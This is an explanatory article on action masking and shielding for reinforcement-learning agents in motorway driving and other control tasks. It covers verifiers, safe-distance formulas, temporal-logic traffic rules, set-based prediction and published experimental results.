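# Action masking and shielding for reinforcement-learning agents in driving, power systems and other discrete-action control

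## What are action masks and shields?

Action masking and shielding are methods of keeping a reinforcement-learning agent from carrying out actions that break a safety rule. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought higher rewards. This procedure doesn't rule out dangerous actions, so both methods add a second program, the verifier, which tests actions against a model of the car, ship or power grid being controlled. A mask limits the agent's choice to actions that pass the test, while a shield lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a different action if the chosen one fails.

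In the 1980s, control theorists worked out how a supervising controller can disable some of the actions of the controllers below it while they run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) took the shield from earlier work on conventional control software and applied it to learning agents from the first training step onwards.

### A car that learns to drive

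In a simple driving task, an agent controls a car on a three-lane motorway. Once a second, it reads the state, which consists of the car's own lane and speed and the distances and speeds of the vehicles around it, and picks one of five discrete actions: keep lane, change left, change right, accelerate or brake. A simulator then moves the traffic on by one second and returns the new state and a reward, for example one point for every ten metres covered and minus 100 for a crash. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, usually a neural network that gives every action a probability or a value. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones.

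The agent has to try actions to learn how good they are. This is called exploration, and early in training it means driving almost at random. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives exploration as one reason why reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during training. The paper adds that safety isn't guaranteed after training either, because an agent that always takes the action it considers best can still be wrong.

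### Penalties, cost limits and guarantees

A penalty for crashing does not by itself keep an agent from crashing. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that collects a high reward by driving fast, which also raises its chance of a collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that squeezing into a tight gap gains 1 point and ends in a crash once in 2,000 attempts. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is half a point, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the gap. A penalty of 10,000 raises the expected loss to 5 points, more than the gap is worth. But the agent learns how often the gap ends in a crash only by crashing, and it may squeeze in hundreds of times before it has any reason to stop.

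A more careful approach keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a separate cost. The agent then maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected total cost. This is called a constrained Markov decision process. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the limit. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that the limit applies to the average over all starting states and trips, so even the best solution can break the constraint on individual trips. During training, the usual algorithms penalise cost with a weight that rises while the agent is over the limit, and Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that violations can continue until the weight settles. A limit on the average is sensible for fuel use, but Zhao and colleagues argue that collision avoidance needs a constraint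 that holds at every step.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava in a small grid world, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and minus 1 for falling in. Without a mask, the agent ended up with a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. This was a mild test of penalties, since the penalty for falling was no larger than the reward for reaching the goal. In a drone-delivery simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, however, the unprotected agent did eventually learn to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it. Penalties can therefore work, but the agent first goes through a run of collisions, and there is no proof that it won't collide again.

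*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. Penalties and cost limits are soft constraints, which let the agent try any action but usually make it safer with training. They are convenient because they need no model of the system. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation, while a hard guarantee is a proof that the specification always holds, in training and in use, provided that the stated assumptions are true.

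Probabilistic guarantees are hard to enforce because small permitted risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action has a 0.1 chance of disaster, a cautious one has none, and the agent must keep its total risk over four steps to 0.1. A shield based only on the current state will allow the risky action at every step, because the agent could always be cautious afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

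A shield can avoid this by tracking the risks already taken, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both enforce such a threshold and leave every safe policy alone. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, each place offers an action that leads to certain disaster, and the threshold is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place fails with probability 0.5, which the threshold allows, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the place where the agent has landed, so it cannot distinguish the two policies and must sometimes interfere with the acceptable one. This conflict disappears when the requirement is absolute safety, as the proof below shows.

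The environment's probabilities may not be known beforehand. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and build shields whose guarantees hold with high confidence.

### The verifier and three ways of using it

The verifier is a function φ(s, a) of a state s and an action a. It returns 1 if it can establish that the action is safe in that state and 0 otherwise. It may return 0 for a safe action, but it must never return 1 for an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that this asymmetry arises because the verifier typically computes a region larger than the set of states the system could really reach, then approves the action only if the whole region is acceptable. If the region is too large, the verifier rejects harmless lane changes. A verifier that rejected every action except standing at the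 roadside would meet the definition but be useless, so verifiers should be judged by how few safe actions they reject.

Let A(s) be the set of actions that the verifier approves in state s. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to confine an agent to this set.

Masking removes everything outside A(s) before the agent chooses. If the policy gives each action a probability π(a | s), the masked policy is

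πₘ(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), with the sum running over the actions a′ in A(s).

The factor φ sets the probability of every rejected action to zero, and the division makes the rest add up to 1 again. Suppose the network in the motorway example gives 0.30 to keeping the lane, 0.40 to changing left, 0.10 to changing right, 0.15 to accelerating and 0.05 to braking. A van is coming up fast on the left and the car ahead is close, so the verifier rejects "left" and "accelerate". The other three probabilities add up to 0.45. Dividing by that sum gives 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67 for keeping the lane, 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22 for changing right and 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.11 for braking. Keeping the lane is still three times as likely as changing right. An agent that works with values instead of probabilities simply takes the highest-valued action in A(s).

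Replacement leaves the policy alone and checks its output. If the chosen action passes, the car carries it out. If not, the car carries out some approved action instead, either one drawn at random from A(s) or a fixed fallback such as braking. The resulting behaviour can differ a good deal from that of a mask, even with the same network and the same verifier:

| Action | Policy alone | With a mask | Replacement by braking | Replacement at random |
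|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Change left | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change right | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Accelerate | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

All three arrangements are equally safe. But the car that falls back on braking now brakes in 60% of such situations, although its network rarely selected braking. The effect on learning is disputed.

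Replacement still has practical advantages. A mask must check every action at every step, so the computation grows with the number of actions, whereas replacement with a fixed fallback checks only the action the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that replacement also works on a trained agent, and that the agent needs no information about the shield. They also suggest a compromise in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first one that passes.

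Projection replaces a rejected action with the nearest approved one. This is natural for continuous controls. For example, if a steering angle of 5 degrees is rejected and 3 degrees is the largest approved angle, the car steers 3 degrees. Projection suits discrete actions badly because someone has to define "nearest", such as by deciding whether braking or accelerating is closer to a left lane change. Numbering the actions from 1 to 5 would produce distances, but they would reflect only the order of the list. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable distance may not exist for discrete actions, and in their survey of 47 studies with hard guarantees, the work on projection mostly concerns continuous control. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses the nearest safe action only for continuous controls, and for discrete ones it picks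 the safe action to which the agent currently gives the highest value.

The exception is a list whose entries are points on a scale, where the distance between two actions is meaningful. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses discrete control commands for a hypersonic aircraft. After masking, its agent looks first among the approved commands close to the previous one, which keeps the control surfaces from moving abruptly.

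Studies use these terms inconsistently. Alshiekh and colleagues use "shield" for both arrangements, calling a mask "preemptive" shielding and replacement "post-posed" shielding. Könighofer and colleagues shorten these to "pre-shield" and "post-shield". *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses the same two words differently, with a pre-shield operating during training and a post-shield added afterward. Other authors use "shield" only for replacement. From here on, regardless of a study's own terms, an action mask is a filter that acts before the agent chooses, and a shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it and replaces it if it fails, which makes projection one kind of shield.

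### Why checking one action at a time can be enough

A verifier checks one action at a time, but the safety guarantee covers the whole trajectory. The guarantee can be proved by induction, provided the verifier approves an action only if every possible next state is safe and has at least one approved action.

Suppose the agent starts in a safe state with at least one approved action, and the system carries out only approved actions. If the state s at step t is safe and A(s) is not empty, the agent takes an action from A(s). By the rule, whatever happens next, the state at step t + 1 is also safe and has an approved action. Since this property holds at the start, it holds for the entire journey. If the journey has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe, because the agent takes no further action.

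This argument holds for any policy, whether the network has trained for a month or has random weights, so a hard guarantee can cover training as well as use. The guarantee depends entirely on the verifier. Li and colleagues use the same induction for an ideal verifier, but their own method learns its safety estimates from data, so they claim no guarantee for the trained agent and measure its safety by experiment.

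The rule is circular, because approving an action now depends on which actions can be approved later. For a small model with finitely many states, Könighofer and colleagues solve this by working backwards. Their algorithm marks the crash states, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The unmarked states are safe, and an action is allowed if it can lead only to them. For larger systems, Krasowski and colleagues mention using either a precomputed region that the system can always be kept inside or a prediction that runs forward until the system reaches a place where it can safely stay.

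### Why the next step is not far enough

Checking only whether an action causes a crash within the next second is not enough, as the example of a car approaching a wall shows. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the wall is 60 metres ahead. Each time the car brakes, it slows by 5 metres per second and then travels for one second at the new speed. Stopping from 20 metres per second therefore takes 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres.

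When the car is 60 metres from the wall, the short-sighted verifier approves keeping speed, since the car will still be 40 metres away a second later. It approves the same action at 40 metres. At 20 metres it rejects keeping speed and approves braking, which leaves the car 5 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second. Even braking would then carry the car 10 metres in the next second, so every action fails the test and the car hits the wall. None of the approved actions caused a crash within a second, but by 20 metres the car could no longer stop in time, because it needed 30 metres.

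A sound verifier approves an action only if the gap that remains afterwards is larger than the stopping distance from the new speed. At 40 metres, keeping speed would leave a gap of 20 metres when the car needs 30 to stop, so the verifier rejects it. Braking would leave 25 metres when the car needs 15, so the verifier approves it. Braking will also pass at every later step, as the induction requires, because each second of braking reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount.

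Alshiekh and colleagues make the same argument with a car heading for a cliff, and also work through a less obvious case, a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve has to stay in each new position for three seconds. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres. Their shield forbids opening it above 93, because three seconds of inflow with nothing flowing out could add 6 litres.

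Looking far enough ahead is still an open problem where no full model exists. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that one established family of probabilistic shields typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. They train a separate network to estimate whether a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely. This made training considerably safer in their navigation tests, though a learned estimate is weaker than a stopping distance that anyone can calculate.

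### When no action passes

If the verifier rejects all five actions, the denominator in the masked-policy formula is zero and the masked policy is undefined. The assumptions of the induction rule this out, but it does happen with real verifiers. A cautious verifier that predicts the surrounding traffic afresh every second may reject every action even though a safe one exists.

When the verifier finds no other safe action, the agent can take the fail-safe action, a fallback manoeuvre that the verifier has checked in advance. Krasowski and colleagues describe a scheme from predictive control that works this way. At each step the controller looks for an action together with a complete plan that ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as a standstill. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and keeps the rest of the plan. If it finds none at the next step, it follows the stored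 plan until it finds a new one or the system reaches the safe end point. The stored plan counts as an approved action, so the induction still holds.

Braking whenever the verifier finds no safe action is not necessarily fail-safe. It is fail-safe in front of the wall only because the verifier has always kept the gap larger than the stopping distance. With the short-sighted verifier, the car would still have crashed even if braking had been the fallback. On a level crossing, or with a lorry close behind, a sudden stop may be the worst available action.

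If the system enters a state that the verifier considers lost, perhaps because another driver did something the model doesn't cover, the hard guarantee no longer applies and designers can only limit the damage. Pranger and Könighofer's mask falls back on the actions with the lowest calculated risk. Könighofer and colleagues mention switching to a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or lowering the safety requirement.

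## How is a traffic rule turned into a test on an action?

A traffic rule becomes a test when someone replaces its words with quantities that a program can measure. German law, for example, requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if that vehicle brakes suddenly, but a verifier can't evaluate "enough". In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned this rule and eight others for German motorways into formulas. They collected the relevant passages from German law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. Then they defined measurable terms such as "in the same lane" and combined them into a formula for each rule.

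### Deriving the safe distance

Two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed v and the front one at speed u. Both can brake at b metres per second squared. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, it stops after u²/2b metres. The rear car keeps its speed for the reaction time t, which takes it vt metres, and then needs another v²/2b metres to stop. It avoids a collision if the gap at the start is larger than

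d = vt + v²/2b − u²/2b.

If a car travels at 30 m/s behind another travelling at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 8 m/s² for both, the safe distance is 12 + 56.25 − 25 = 43.25 metres.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough if the front car can brake at least as hard as the rear one, which Maierhofer and colleagues assume. If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 10 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of 12 + 45 − 50 = 7 metres. At that gap, the cars collide in under a second, long before either would have stopped.

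As with the car approaching the wall, the verifier tests the situation after the action. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, so the rear car currently complies, and the agent's chosen action is to keep its speed for another second. The front car might brake at 8 m/s² during that second, covering 16 metres and slowing to 12 m/s. The gap would shrink to 36 metres while the safe distance rose to 59.25 metres, so the verifier rejects the action. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² straight away, it covers 26 metres and slows to 22 m/s. The gap is then 40 metres and the safe distance about 30, so the verifier accepts braking.

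### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The distance formula covers a single moment, but most traffic rules also involve time. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements, and it has three basic operators:

- "Always" (written G, for "globally") requires a condition to hold at every moment, such as staying below the speed limit.
- "Eventually" (F, for "finally") requires it to hold at some later moment, such as having left the junction.
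- "Until" (U) requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. For example, a car stays behind the stop line until the light turns green.

Maierhofer and colleagues use a version called metric temporal logic, which adds time windows, so that F[0, 3 s] means "within three seconds". They also use two operators that refer to the past, "once" (O) and "previously" (P). With the vehicle names left out, their safe-distance rule is

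G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cuts in ∧ P(¬cuts in) ) ⇒ safe distance ).

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The formula requires the car to always keep a safe distance from another vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds. The part with P identifies the start of the cut-in, when "cuts in" is true but was false just before. The program checks the formula for every vehicle within sensor range.

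The three-second exemption is fair to a driver when another car has just cut in ahead, but it means a car can obey the rule and still be too close to stop in time. A verifier that has to prevent collisions therefore needs more than this formula.

Another of the nine rules uses "eventually". It forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on the slip road will eventually join the motorway. A program checking a recording can look up whether the vehicle joined, but a verifier in a moving car has to predict what the other driver might do.

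*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Researchers have also written rules for ships in temporal logic, and the limit on a power line can be written with only one temporal operator, "always".

### What the law leaves open

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic laws are imprecise partly because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. The person who writes the formula has to supply the missing numbers. These are some of the values they chose for their evaluation:

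| Term | Chosen value |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.3 s |
| Hardest braking | 10 m/s² for the car itself, 10.5 m/s² for others |
| Time to restore the distance after a cut-in | 3 s |
| Braking "abruptly" | Harder than 2 m/s² |
| Impeding traffic | At least 15 m/s below the speed the car could drive |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| "Slightly" faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |

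The same sentence of law can reasonably require considerably different distances, depending on these choices. With their reaction time and braking limits, the car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s needs 35 metres instead of 43.25. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, on a wet road where both cars can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 74.5 metres.

The formaliser also decides whether the test returns a yes or no answer or a degree of compliance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes signal temporal logic, which can assign a number to how well a car satisfies a rule. If the safe distance is 43.25 metres, a gap of 50 metres could score +6.75 and a gap of 40 metres could score −3.25. A mask needs only the sign of this score, while a reward can also use its size.

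Recent work has made formulas more expressive and easier to produce. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combines statements about time with statements about space. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system in which a large language model translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Manas and colleagues note that encoding a whole traffic code is arduous and that researchers often start with a subset. Automatic translation could therefore save a lot of work, although someone still has to decide how hard the car in front can brake.

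Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that developers typically bury traffic rules in various parts of a vehicle's software and should instead state them explicitly in one place.

### Predicting where others could be

In the 50-metre example, the verifier had to allow for the front car braking. Set-based prediction does this for every road user by computing a region that contains every position each of them could reach under stated limits. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) builds this region in several steps.

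The program first adds "phantom" road users at the edges of the sensors' view, in case someone is hidden there, and treats them like detected ones. For each road user, it starts with a range of positions and speeds, because sensors aren't exact. It then extends the range forward in time under a physical limit, by default 8 m/s² of acceleration or braking for motor vehicles. A car travelling at 20 m/s will be between 16 and 24 metres further on after one second. After three seconds, it will be between 25 metres further on, if it braked to a stop, and 96 metres, if it accelerated throughout.

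Further limits shrink the region. Engines accelerate a car less at high speed, and Koschi's default engine limit reduces the 96 metres to about 71. Traffic rules shrink the region more by excluding cases where another vehicle reverses, leaves the road, exceeds the speed limit by more than 20%, or merges in front of the controlled car without a safe distance. The program computes a region for each group of limits and keeps only their overlap.

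If the programmer forgets a rule that binds other drivers, the method becomes overly cautious, because the predicted region is too large and the verifier rejects some harmless actions. But nothing enforces a rule that binds the controlled car if the programmer leaves it out.

Road users sometimes break the assumptions, and the program then loosens the limit for that road user. Koschi ran the prediction during four drives of 17 km each near Munich in March 2019. The program had to raise the assumed top speed of 2 m/s in about 6% of its predictions for pedestrians. It also had to drop the assumption that cyclists stay on the mapped lanes in 31% of the cyclist predictions. Most violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, but some people did break the rules.

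### States that stay safe

A prediction covers only a few seconds because the regions soon fill the road, so a plan must also end in a safe state. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff (2018) call a state invariably safe if a car in that state can avoid collisions indefinitely.

They define these states by working backwards. Standing still behind a stopped vehicle, in a place where stopping is allowed, is safe. A moving car is in a safe state if it can reach such a stop, or another state already defined as safe, without a collision.

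Computing all of these states takes too long in traffic, so Pek and Althoff count a state as safe if it meets either of two simple conditions: the car keeps the safe distance, or it has room to swerve into the next lane and keeps a safe distance there. Swerving helps at higher speeds. In one of their examples, a car travelling at 13.5 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The faster car would need about 20 metres if it only braked, but it can still swerve into the other lane if it reacts within 0.15 seconds.

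In another example, a car has two plans for overtaking, both collision-free for the full 3.5 seconds. The first ends at 10.3 m/s, and the second ends less than three metres further on at 11.1 m/s. The car can still stop behind the next vehicle after the first plan, but not after the second.

### Testing an action together with its ending

An action such as "change left and accelerate" is not precise enough to test. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, give their agent 63 regular actions, made up of three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations. They turn these actions into a mask as follows:

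1. The verifier discards actions that make no sense, such as a change into a lane that doesn't exist.
2. A motion planner turns each remaining action into a precise trajectory.
3. The verifier attaches a fail-safe ending. The car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes.
4. It checks that every state on the way, including the ending, keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead. For a lane change, it also checks the vehicles in the target lane.
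5. It checks that the car never occupies part of a junction that another vehicle could have reached by then.

The agent chooses among the actions that pass. If none pass, the car follows the fail-safe ending of its previous action. Because the verifier checks only two endings, it is fast enough for training, but it also rejects an action whose only safe ending is a swerve.

The same idea can protect any planner. In Koschi's 2020 paper with Pek, Manzinger and Althoff, included in his dissertation, the verifier checks only the first part of the intended trajectory, then searches for a fail-safe trajectory to complete it. The team tested this method on recorded city traffic with a planner that ignored all other road users. On a left turn, the car followed the fail-safe trajectories, braking at up to 6 m/s² and waiting at the junction for less than two seconds before turning safely. *SanDRA*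 (2025) applies reachability analysis, the mathematics behind set-based prediction, to driving decisions made by a large language model.

### Legal safety

These checks prove that the car won't collide with anyone who stays inside the predicted region, and traffic law determines much of that region. Under this standard, which Koschi calls legal safety, the car must avoid collisions with road users who do anything the traffic rules allow, but a collision caused by someone else's violation doesn't count against it. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff adopt the same convention, so even if their agent never causes a collision, it may still be in one caused by someone else's violation.

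Such a limit is justified because no car can prevent another from driving into the back of it, so absolute safety is impossible. Assuming that others might do anything physically possible would also stop traffic, since an oncoming car could always swerve across the road and a verifier would never approve driving past it. Traffic rules provide a less demanding standard that courts already use. Althoff and colleagues add that compliance is fully controllable unless others break the rules, so responsible operators can avoid liability claims.

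The main objection is that people often break traffic rules. Maierhofer and colleagues themselves found that 37% of recorded motorway vehicles failed to keep a safe distance and 22% broke the speed rule. Koschi's program limits pedestrians to 2 m/s by default. A child who runs into the road exceeds this limit, and the program can loosen it only after the child has started running. Pek told the online magazine Inverse that a car is "100 percent safe against legal safety", but according to the article, this standard excludes someone who purposely drives into traffic.

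Drivers are also legally required to do more than trust others to obey the rules. Under the Vienna Convention, they must take precautions to avoid endangering pedestrians, including those who shouldn't be on the road. In one of the recorded scenes, a man looking at his phone was about to cross in front of the car. The car slowed down in time only because the researchers had widened his predicted region to include jaywalking.

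As a partial remedy, *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (2017) divides a plan into sections where the car is safe indefinitely and sections where a broken assumption could lead to a collision. It then makes the second kind as short as possible.

Legal safety is a sensible minimum, and much better than stating no standard. But it only covers collisions that are the agent's fault, and passengers can also be hurt in collisions that others cause. A study that uses it should report all collisions as well as those its agent caused.

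### When rules conflict

A strict verifier can leave the car stuck when traffic rules conflict. If a van blocks the car's lane and a solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one, a verifier that enforces "always stay in the lane" rejects every action that would take the car past the van. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) note that German rules generally forbid crossing a solid line but make an exception for situations like this one.

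Whoever formalises a rule could write the exception into the formula, but would have to foresee every such case. A rulebook ranks the rules instead. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues define it as a set of rules with an order of priority, where each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. If the order is complete, the better of two manoeuvres is the one that less severely violates the highest-ranked rule on which they differ.

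Suppose the ranking puts avoiding collisions first, not blocking traffic second and respecting the solid line third:

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Blocks traffic | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on into the van | Yes | No | 0 m |
| Pass in front of an oncoming car | Yes | No | 20 m |
| Stay behind the van | No | Yes | 0 m |
| Pass once the road is clear | No | No | 20 m |

The first rule eliminates the first two manoeuvres and the second favours passing over waiting, so the car crosses the line once the road is clear. Under such a ranking, the car breaks a lower rule only to avoid breaking a higher one. Without the rule against blocking traffic, staying behind the van would break no rule, and the car would wait there indefinitely.

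Censi and colleagues order their rules only partially, so some pairs have no ranking and the rulebook may not determine every choice. Manas and colleagues describe a later version that makes every pair comparable. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies strict ranking to motion planning.

Bogdoll and colleagues built a rulebook into an agent's reward and tested it in 1,000 simulated scenes with a blocked lane. The penalties for a collision, for leaving the lane and for leaving the road normally all have a weight of 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, the weights for leaving the lane and the road drop to 0.1, so the agent can drive around the obstacle with only a small penalty. The reward for reaching the goal encourages it to do so.

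These penalties are weaker than a strict ranking. The lane penalty grows with the distance driven, so a long enough detour could incur a larger penalty than a collision unless the designer sets the collision penalty high enough. The penalties are also soft constraints, and no verifier blocks a dangerous pass. The agent's software receives a signal from the simulator when an obstacle is near, but a real car would have to detect obstacles with its sensors.

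### What a compliance rate measures

Studies often summarise an agent's behaviour as a compliance rate, the share of vehicles or trips that satisfied the formalised rules. Maierhofer and colleagues calculated such rates for human drivers, using recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limit | 77.92% |
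| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No overtaking on the right | 99.17% |
| No impeding of traffic | 99.79% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| No reversing or U-turns | 100% |
| Emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All eight together | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores are weak evidence that drivers follow those rules, because the situations the rules cover never arose in the recordings. For example, a car that never meets congestion automatically obeys the emergency-lane rule. The ninth rule, on vehicles joining from a slip road, was left out because the recordings contained no slip roads.

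The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one. Most offenders either followed too closely or drove too fast.

Compliance rates also depend on the length of the recording, because a rule that must "always" hold fails if the car breaks it even briefly. If a driver had a 90% chance of complying in each ten-second interval, independent of the others, the chance of complying for a full minute would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. These recordings lasted only several seconds each, so the same drivers would probably have lower compliance rates over a whole journey. Testing an agent on short trips raises its compliance rate in the same way.

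A yes-or-no compliance rate is the same whether a car is one metre too close or thirty. The rate also depends on the thresholds chosen. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is quick for a human, and a more realistic value would have put even more drivers in violation. If a study has no rule against blocking traffic, an agent can also reach a high rate by barely moving, so its compliance rate means little without its goal-reaching rate.

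## What have masks and shields achieved in car following and lane changing?

In simulated motorway driving, the best masks have eliminated collisions caused by the agent, both during and after training. However, the masked agent usually drives more cautiously, and loses the vehicle it should follow or misses its goal. The collision rate also depends on how other drivers behave. In a 2026 test in which other cars forced their way into the agent's lane, even the best agent crashed in about 5 to 13% of runs.

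### A proof for cruise control

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used this task to show how a mathematical proof about a controller can protect a learning agent.

They describe the controller and the cars in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a program makes a decision every so often and physical quantities change continuously in between. The safety claim has the form

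start condition → [(control; motion)*] safe.

"Control" lists the actions the program may take and the conditions for each, and "motion" is a set of differential equations. The star means the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "safe" must hold in every state the system can then reach. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which uses the same induction as the argument for checking one action at a time.

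The cruise-control model has only two quantities, the gap g and the relative speed w, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. The follower can drop back with relative acceleration A, close in with relative acceleration B, or hold its relative speed. It may always drop back, and it may hold only when w is zero. It may close in for up to T seconds only if

g + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/2A.

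The left side is the gap after T seconds of closing in. The right side is the distance the follower would then need to stop getting closer. Suppose the follower is closing at 4 m/s, decides once a second, and has B = 2 m/s² and A = 4 m/s². After another second, the gap has shrunk by 5 metres and the follower is closing at 6 m/s, so it needs another 36/8 = 4.5 metres. The action passes only if the current gap is at least 9.5 metres.

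A tool called ModelPlex derives two tests from the proof that run while the car drives. The controller monitor passes an action only if the proved controller could have chosen it in the current state. This makes it a verifier, and Fulton and Platzer use it as an action mask. The model monitor compares the states before and after an action, and fails if the equations don't allow the change. In the example above, it would fail if the gap shrank by 7 metres in that second instead of 5.

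While the model monitor passes, the agent chooses among the actions the mask allows. When the monitor fails, the agent may choose any action until the observations fit the model again. The mask is lifted because the proof only holds when the world follows the model's equations, and otherwise the mask might forbid the action that would help. But this leaves the agent unprotected and outside the guarantee just when something unexpected has happened.

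For the test, an agent learned by Q-learning, which here keeps a table with the estimated value of every action in every state. Fulton and Platzer then tried out its policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable:

| Outcome after 100,000 training steps | With the mask | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

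The masked agent crashed from none of the starting states, as the proof predicts, but it lost the leading car from 96% of them. The paper's text says the mask made this outcome less common, but its table shows more than five times as many cases with the mask as without it. Steady following rose from 0.6% to 3.7% with the mask. The unmasked agent is also a weak baseline, because it still crashed from 82% of its starting states and so had barely learned the task.

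In a second test, the simulator had a 5% chance of shifting the cars two units closer together than the model predicted. The masked agent crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on how long it had trained, while the unmasked one crashed from more than 10,500. When the chance rose to 50%, the masked agent crashed from 41 starting states. Rewarding it for returning to states that fit the model reduced that number to 34.

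### Several models instead of one

Relying on a single model is risky because nobody knows beforehand exactly how a car will respond on a given day. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) therefore starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The program allows an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the program removes the candidates whose predictions don't match what happened.

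In an invented example, a car is closing at 10 m/s and commands a relative deceleration of 5 m/s², but its brakes may deliver 60%, 80% or 100% of that. It would need 16.7, 12.5 or 10 metres to stop closing. At first the mask requires 16.7 metres. If the car brakes once and gets the full deceleration, that rules out the 60% and 80% candidates, and the mask then requires only 10 metres. One version of the algorithm speeds this up by favouring safe actions whose outcome would eliminate a candidate.

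The guarantee holds if one of the candidates is correct and at least one action is always safe under all of them. The correct candidate is consistent with everything that happens, so the program never rules it out, and the car takes only actions that this candidate's monitor has approved.

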